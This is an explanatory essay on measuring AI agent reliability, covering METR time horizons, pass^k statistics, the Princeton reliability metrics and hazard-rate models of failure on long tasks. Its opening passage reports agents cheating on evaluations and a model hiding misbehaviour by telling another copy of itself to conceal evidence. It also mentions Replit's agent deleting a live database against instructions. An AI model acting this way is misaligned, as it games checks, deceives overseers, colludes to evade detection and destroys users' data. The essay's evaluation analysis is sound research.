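Counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule for anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent, because a run that only fools the checker hasn't done the job. The rule may understate what the agent could do with better instructions, since METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats.

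All of this assumes that reviewers catch the cheating. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual review, but any exploit they miss counts as a success and raises the horizon. METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that in one kind of incident at OpenAI the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that people had noticed such overt behaviour. It would be more worried by a future model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

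OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of this evaluation before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR knows least about the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. The January revision increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR had added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

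An evaluator needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes. If the agent succeeds at nearly everything, the evaluator can tell that its horizon is long, but not whether it's 20 hours or 200. METR accepts this criticism. Its *February 2026 progress report* said it had to build much longer tasks, and the November update includes some. Adding long tasks had already reduced the uncertainty once. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original set and 2.3 times on the revised one.

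Building long tasks is slow and expensive because somebody has to spend days or weeks on each one before METR can time it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, predicted that the writer's colleagues would struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of 2026.

Human times are also uncertain for shorter tasks. METR's calculation treats each task's length as an exact number, even where only a few people attempted it or nobody finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included:

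- The confidence intervals on the horizons became 14% wider.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense, because averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up.
- A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
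- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

The trend is more reliable than the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that affects long tasks differently from short ones can change the trend. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. If METR did this, the times for those tasks would be too short, and recent models' horizons would be too low compared with those of older models.

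Another objection is that human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for some task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

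This matters especially for 80% horizons, which are much shorter than 50% horizons and so stay in the flat region longer. In that region, a model only slightly better than its predecessor could appear much better. Fithian suggests still publishing time horizons, but with diagnostic plots that show where the scale is uneven.

### Clean tasks and messy work

The most important criticism for anyone using an agent is that METR's test tasks differ from much real work. The tasks have clear instructions, contain everything the agent needs, and come with a program that can score the result. Lee points out that real work is often connected to other tasks and involves other people. Goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished job is any good.

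METR largely agrees. Its original research found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that their performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also says its estimates of how long tasks take humans fit a new hire or a freelance contractor better than someone who already knows the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different absolute horizons.

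Data from inside AI companies gives some idea of how large the difference is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that between March and October 2026, the share of real research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed more than half of the tasks in both groups, months after METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of tasks that take a person 12 hours.

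In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, badly mislead people about real work. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend to newer models are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure.

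Those ratios exaggerate the error in METR's own measurements, because Naam compares real work with extrapolations. The last METR measurement that Naam cites at 80% is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Some of that difference may come from how people estimate task length. Naam notes that a specialist might finish a METR task up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a four-hour METR task could take them as little as 24 minutes. But ten times is the top of the range, and OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than Claude Mythos Preview, so messiness very likely explains a good part of the gap.

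Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, which is more worrying for reliability. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar result. If METR's logistic formula also holds for OpenAI's tasks, and the middle of each time band represents its tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are extrapolated a long way from just two data points for each month, and changing one success rate by a percentage point can move them by several minutes. But if the pattern is real, METR's finding that the two horizons grow together doesn't apply to messy work, where agents would be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

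The test can also understate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than you would expect from the agents' measured horizons. These jobs were unusually well specified, and an agent could keep checking its work against a known standard.

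So length is only one of the things that make work hard for an agent. In OpenAI's breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Task length does not account for most of that difference.

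## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

A time horizon comes from average success rates, so it doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again at a task it has just completed. To measure this, evaluators run each task several times and summarise the results with two statistics. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Evaluators average both over all the tasks in a test.

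### At least once or every time

The imaginary agents A and B from earlier both succeed on 60% of attempts, but they score very differently on the two statistics when each task is attempted eight times.

| Agent | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | Over 99.9% | About 1.7% |

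B's figures are $1 - 0.4^8$ and $0.6^8$.

The choice between pass@8 and pass^8 depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. If a programmer can run eight attempts and keep one that passes a good set of tests, pass@8 is the right figure and B is the better agent. If every attempt takes effect, as when an airline's agent issues refunds, pass^8 is much more relevant because every customer needs the right refund.

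To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs a task $n$ times and counts $c$ successes. The obvious estimate, $(c/n)^k$, is too high on average when there are few runs. The standard estimates instead consider every possible group of $k$ runs:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on three of five runs. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%, and nine contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. Wang and colleagues point out that the formulas assume earlier attempts leave everything outside the agent unchanged. If the first run cancels a booking and nobody resets the database, the second run is a different task.

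Raising the average success rate to the power $k$ avoids the repeated runs and gives the right pass^k for B, but it would give A a pass^8 of 1.7% instead of 60%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when tasks differ in difficulty, this shortcut can only underestimate pass^k, and suggests treating a large gap between the estimate and the measured value as a sign that the runs aren't independent.

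### The customer-service test behind pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test in which an agent does customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money.

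Yao and colleagues revised each customer's instructions until only one final state of the database was correct. Software checks that the agent reached that state and gave the customer the information she needed, whatever course the conversation took. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule, because if it processes a return without asking for confirmation, the database ends up in the same state as if it had asked.

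Each repetition uses the same instructions and the same starting database, so results differ only because the two models phrase things differently each time. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. The shortcut would have given 2%, so GPT-4o was between A and B.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents built on newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks that involve changing stored records.

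| Model | Average success | Solved all 20 times | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same average success rate, and a leaderboard based on single runs would put Sonnet slightly ahead. But Astra succeeded in every run on more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet did, while Sonnet succeeded at least once on many more tasks. A company that can check attempts and discard the failures might well prefer Sonnet. For unattended work, Astra is clearly better, provided the company knows which tasks Astra never solves.

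These totals are not enough to compare two versions of an agent. An update could make the agent reliable on ten tasks and unreliable on ten others without changing pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a paired test, which compares the two versions task by task.

### The Princeton study

Repeating a task under identical conditions measures only part of an agent's reliability. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control. They found four recurring concerns and used them to define twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The main formulas are below.

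| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result | $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether success survives changed conditions | $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}/\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}},\,1)$ |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence predicts success | $1 - \text{mean of } (c-y)^2$ |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | $1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$ |

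In the consistency formula, $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Agent A would therefore score 1. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. Several readers noticed the error, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. The new formula slightly overstates consistency when there are few runs. For example, a task with a true success rate of 50% will average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

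The consistency dimension also covers how an agent reaches its result. Two metrics compare the types of action it takes in different runs and their order, and another measures how much cost and running time vary. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that charges a customer's card sometimes before checking stock and sometimes after. Either sequence may work, but each leaves different problems if the agent crashes halfway.

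The robustness tests changed three things:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words but the same meaning.
- The researchers changed the format of the data and tools, so that a departure time might appear as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".
- They injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls.

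To measure predictability, the researchers had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. In the formula, $c$ is this rating rescaled to 0–1, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers also calculated calibration and discrimination separately. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that gives every task 70% and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results to check.

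The safety scores come from GPT-4o, which checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without verifying the customer's identity. $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks with no violation. For tasks with a violation, $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity of each task's worst violation.

The researchers ran 15 models five times on every task. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. One test was GAIA, with 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The remaining 24 had mistakes. For example, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy didn't allow it to cancel.

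Where possible, the researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from their output. They acknowledge that this may overstate the reliability of agents that perform best with some randomness.

### Which parts of reliability improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The improvements were very uneven, as two OpenAI models released four months apart illustrate. The GAIA scores come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for that test, and the τ-bench scores come from the university's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

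| | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 63% | 60% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tasks without violations | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

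Consistency improved least. GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more likely to get the same result each time. Across all 15 models, agents usually chose similar types of action on each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

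Calibration improved in most recent models, especially Anthropic's. Some of this may be a by-product of accuracy. If an overconfident agent keeps giving similar ratings but gets more tasks right, the gap between its confidence and its success rate shrinks. This explanation fits the τ-bench results well, since GPT-5.5's accuracy was 19 points higher than GPT-5.2's and its calibration 16 points higher. It doesn't fit the GAIA results, where accuracy rose by 30 points and calibration by only 7.

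Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it declined in some of the newest models. Poor discrimination makes it hard for users to review only the doubtful results. If an agent accurately estimates that it fails a third of the time but can't identify which third, its user still has to check almost as much as they would without the estimate.

Rewording affected some models much more than others, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different web search. Injected faults barely affected most models, but the test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. Retrying fixes about 90% of the faulty calls, so the agent would have to handle an error on only about 2% of all calls.

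Recent models broke far fewer rules than early ones. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, broke no rules in 36% of tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The headline result depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score, which is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Whether repeated runs have the same result makes up only a third of the consistency score, and so a ninth of the total. An agent could go from completely erratic to perfectly consistent results and gain only 0.11 overall. Robustness makes up a third of the total, but it was already near its maximum for many models, so it had little room to rise.

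Leaving safety out also makes progress look slower. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, overall reliability on τ-bench rose by 0.18. If safety counted equally with the other three dimensions, overall reliability would have risen by 0.24. Leaving safety out is sensible, but the overall score then omits one of the clearest improvements.

An agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 13% of GAIA questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest of any model. Scoring failures this way is defensible if the aim is to separate consistency from capability, but a buyer who wants to know whether the work will get done also needs pass^k. A fault in the scaffold can therefore raise the consistency score. Before the final version, Princeton found that a missing software component had made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel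 file attached.

Haiku's score also weakens the claim that capability and consistency are unrelated. Weak models can be consistent because they nearly always fail, which hides any tendency for stronger models to succeed more consistently. In the combined results for both tests, the four most accurate agents also had the four highest outcome consistency scores, between 0.81 and 0.87. The relationship is loose, since GPT-5.5, the fifth most accurate, scored only 0.71.

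The choice of scale also affects forecasts. In their essay about the study, Rabanser and colleagues note that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

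On that view, the fair comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removes. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by 48%, while the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score fell by 40%. On GAIA the figures were 44% and 25%. So, at least for this pair of models, reliability's lag behind accuracy is fairly clear on GAIA's open-ended questions and doubtful on τ-bench's structured customer service tasks. According to Princeton's website, GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. That predecessor can't be the version of GPT-5.2 in the table, so it is presumably the version that spends more time reasoning.

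Two tests are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The researchers used only one scaffold for each test and stopped agents after five minutes on a τ-bench task and ten on a GAIA task, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that take hours. They list the narrow coverage and the use of a language model to judge safety among the study's limitations, and they plan to test products such as Claude Code and Codex.

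Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file in their working folder or in copies of the test online. Princeton closed these loopholes and reran the models for the final version, so the current scores are more trustworthy than those in the preprint.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have exposed the problems behind several well-known failures in advance. In one of them, New York City's business chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. A test of outcome consistency would probably have caught that. The argument is weaker for Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions not to change it. The relevant metric can reveal destructive behaviour only if the test includes something the agent could destroy. The researchers matched the metrics to the incidents after the fact and didn't test the products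 involved.

### The researchers' replies

The most important objection to reliability metrics is that they will become redundant as agents approach perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from that point, that developers keep creating harder tests, and that in the meantime accuracy alone doesn't show how an agent fails. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra support their reply. The two agents had success rates of 59% and 58%, but one was more than twice as likely as the other to solve a task on all 20 runs.

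The reply is less convincing when the job is fixed. A harder test is irrelevant to a company that only wants an agent to process refunds. If the agent gets 99.99% of refunds right, the company still needs to measure how severe the errors are, but measuring consistency and calibration adds little.

The researchers respond to the charge that their choice of metrics is subjective by saying that they based the dimensions on established engineering fields and settled the list before running any experiments. Settling the list first rules out choosing metrics to produce a slow trend, but other reasonable choices might have produced a faster one.

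Some people also object that reliability in this sense isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, isn't much use if it produces the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight or drop dimensions to suit their purpose. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, adopts many of the same measures but reports them separately and sets a minimum for each before testing begins. That avoids most of the problems with the overall score, since a high mark for handling timeouts can't make up for erratic results.

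### Repeated runs on newer models

Princeton hasn't published scores for any model released after May 2026. Other researchers have run newer models repeatedly but measured only success, not the other dimensions. The table shows how often GPT-6 Astra repeated a success in the business tasks and three other tests. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage data analysis, *Unsatz* (2026) tests scientific discovery in simulated worlds, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) sets engineering tasks in unfamiliar code.

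| Test | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DMAIC-Bench* (one group of 48 tasks) | 3 | 20 | 17 |
| *Unsatz* (20 tasks) | 3 | 16 | 8 |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | 5 | 36 | 15 |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 20 | 360 | 231 |

Astra did better on the last test than on two of the others, even though the last test had the most runs and so gave it the most chances to fail. This suggests that the kind of work matters a great deal. On the scientific and engineering tests, Astra failed to repeat its success on half or more of the tasks it could solve.

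Consistency now appears to be improving on some work. In the business tasks, pass^20 rose from 22% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 47% for the later GPT-6 Astra, while pass@20 fell from 87% to 71%. The newer model solves fewer tasks but is much more dependable on the ones it does solve. This is one company's models on one test, so it doesn't overturn Princeton's conclusion, but it does show that reliability doesn't always lag behind capability.

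Other current models are less consistent. In the engineering test, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of runs, slightly more than Astra's 23.4%. It solved 47 tasks at least once but only nine on all five runs, compared with 15 for Astra.

Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more between runs than any other model's, but its total for the whole test was the most stable, at plus or minus 0.4 points, because the variations cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same effect in repeated runs of 50 tasks. Average scores hardly changed, but of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. A repeatable benchmark total therefore doesn't mean that a customer will get the same result each time on a particular task.

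## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Repeated runs measure how consistently an agent completes a given task, but they don't explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes that an agent simply has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would then complete a two-day task only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

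### A constant failure rate

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment after surviving so far. If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its success rate decays like a radioactive isotope, and its 50% time horizon $h$ is its half-life. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

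Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h\,\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,h.$$

If an agent completes each of three equal stretches of work 80% of the time, it completes all three about 51% of the time, so the 50% horizon should be roughly three times the 80% horizon.

This is the earlier compounding calculation, but it doesn't require defining a step. The predicted success rate for an hour-long task is the same whether you treat it as one piece or six ten-minute pieces. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

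The ratio between the two horizons is an easy test of the idea. The table takes its figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Ord, for GPT-5 from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These three pairs are METR's first published estimates, which it has since revised.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
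|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent with a constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

So success falls more gradually with length than Ord's formula implies. For a given 50% horizon, agents do worse than the formula implies on short tasks and better on long ones. The table is hard to extend to newer models because each ratio depends on an accurate 50% horizon, and METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, on the same day as its early result for Claude Mythos Preview.

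Part of the gap comes from METR's use of a logistic curve, in which a strong agent almost never fails a very short task. When one does, the whole curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this record is strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, making the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at least 0.22.

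For recent models, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be about 0.30, close to what Ord predicted. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits METR's original data, which implies a ratio of 0.29 for GPT-5 instead of 0.18. The failure rate probably isn't constant, but it may vary much less than the headline figures suggest.

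### Mixed tasks or a falling failure rate

If the curve really is flatter, one explanation is that the failure rate falls during a run. An agent that has got past the start has probably understood the task, so it is more likely to finish. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting Weibull curves to METR's data. These curves have a shape parameter that is 1 if the failure rate is constant, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis.

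But tasks of the same length can also differ in how well they suit the agent, and that alone flattens the curve. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 64 hours on half of all tasks and 2 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is 1.4 hours and its 50% horizon is 7.4 hours, a ratio of 0.19. The average success rate drops quickly at first, as the agent fails the tasks that don't suit it, and then slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes are on tasks that do. Anyone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works.

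Ord himself raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. It also weakens the comparison with humans, because METR's human curve pools people of different ability, and the lower human value might only reflect those differences.

Zhao proved that if success follows METR's logistic curve and the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, single runs can't show whether tasks have constant, falling or rising failure rates. Some mix of tasks of any one of these kinds would produce exactly that curve, so more single runs wouldn't help.

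If failure rates fall during a run, it makes sense to watch the first part closely and the rest less closely. If the curve is flat because tasks differ, the user needs to find out which tasks the agent fails, and an hour of smooth work is little reason to trust the agent more.

### What repeated runs show

Running each task twice can distinguish between the explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long, because it faces the same risk for the same total number of minutes. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average, however mixed the tasks are. The task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on both runs should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon.

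If an agent's failure rate falls during a run, it is less likely to fail in the second half of a double-length task than in a fresh attempt at the original, so the two-run horizon should be less than half the ordinary one. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, requiring two successes makes no difference, so the two horizons are equal.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs on the original tasks and 24,008 on the revised ones. For a typical leading model, the estimated two-run horizon is about 76% of the ordinary one on the original tasks and 70% on the revised ones, well above the 50% expected with a constant failure rate. No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same runs, which found that the ordinary horizon was about 2.4 times as long as the horizon for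 four straight successes. With a constant failure rate, it would be four times as long.

An analysis by Fithian and a co-author, which Zhao cites, supports the same conclusion. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So differences between tasks very likely explain much of the flat curve, and Hamilton's result isn't good evidence that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

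For the five leading models in the original data, Zhao rejects a constant or falling failure rate, even when comparing only runs from different batches. That would mean the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded. But this isn't settled, because Zhao cannot reject a constant or falling rate for any of the ten leading models when using only the revised tasks that METR timed with real people.

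The test also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. This can't be checked with METR's data because METR never runs the same task at two lengths, so the result may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time. Faults shared between runs would also make their results agree more often, which would look like a rising failure rate. Zhao recommends cutting the same task off at several points, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

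### Extrapolating to 99%

An 80% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, so it's tempting to extend the curve to 99%. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds of success changes in proportion to the logarithm of task length. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%, which gives

$$\frac{t_{99}}{h} = \left(\frac{t_{80}}{h}\right)^{\ln 99/\ln 4}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which together give an estimated 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. Assuming a constant failure rate and fitting only the 50% point gives $720 \times \log_2(1/0.99)$ minutes, or about 10 minutes. Other assumptions give other answers, and every figure in the last column is an extrapolation.

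| Curve | Points used | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 50% at 12 hours | 10 minutes |
| Constant failure rate | 80% at 70 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Logistic | Both of the above | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | Both of the above | 7 seconds |
| Logistic, after METR's refit with no failures under 15 minutes | 50% at 9 hours, 80% at 2 hours | 4 minutes |

The longest estimate is almost 90 times the shortest, and the data don't clearly favor one curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others. In Hamilton's fits, the two curves' estimates differ even more at 99% success. Ord puts that difference at a factor of 20 and calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

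The 99% horizon in the last row depends heavily on occasional failures at tasks that should be trivial. Changing the results on a few easy tasks moves it from 19 seconds to 4 minutes. METR also tried a curve that caps every agent's success rate at 99.5%, however short the task. If an agent's real ceiling were below 99%, it would have no 99% horizon. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has about 230.

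### An experiment on task length

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how reliability changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by the estimated time a person would need. Ten open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. The table gives results for the plainer scaffold. Partial credit is the weighted share of a task's subtasks that the agent completed.

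| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Success fell sharply as software tasks got longer, but hardly at all for document tasks. One likely reason is that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The number of steps an agent has to take is probably a better guide to difficulty than the time a person would need. But each range of task lengths contains different tasks, so the experiment can't fully separate length from difficulty.

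Success on short tasks also predicted success on long tasks poorly. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both succeeded on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama succeeded on 54.5% of the longest ones and Qwen on 34.3%.

For eight of the ten models in Khanal and colleagues' data, success fell more slowly than independent errors would produce, although the paper claims that it falls faster. The paper treats tasks in the 30–120 minute band as four times as long as the shortest ones, so a model's expected success rate is its short-task rate to the fourth power. It cites Qwen3 30B, which reached 22% against an expected 33%, but Mistral 24B reached 63% against an expected 30%. Four times is also an underestimate, since even a 30-minute task is six times as long as a 5-minute one. A realistic ratio would lower the expected rates, making them even easier to beat.

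The strongest models' results also reportedly vary more on long tasks. The increase is mostly arithmetic, because results have less room to vary at a 94% success rate than at an 83% success rate.

### What goes wrong during a long run

One possible cause of failure is that a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. At each step, the model rereads its earlier output, including any errors. In Zeng and colleagues' programming chains, success drops sharply after a failed step, which fits this explanation but could partly have other causes. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to give the same model two versions of the same history, one with planted errors, and compare its next steps. Zhao lists *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, among the controlled experiments that study this kind of question directly.

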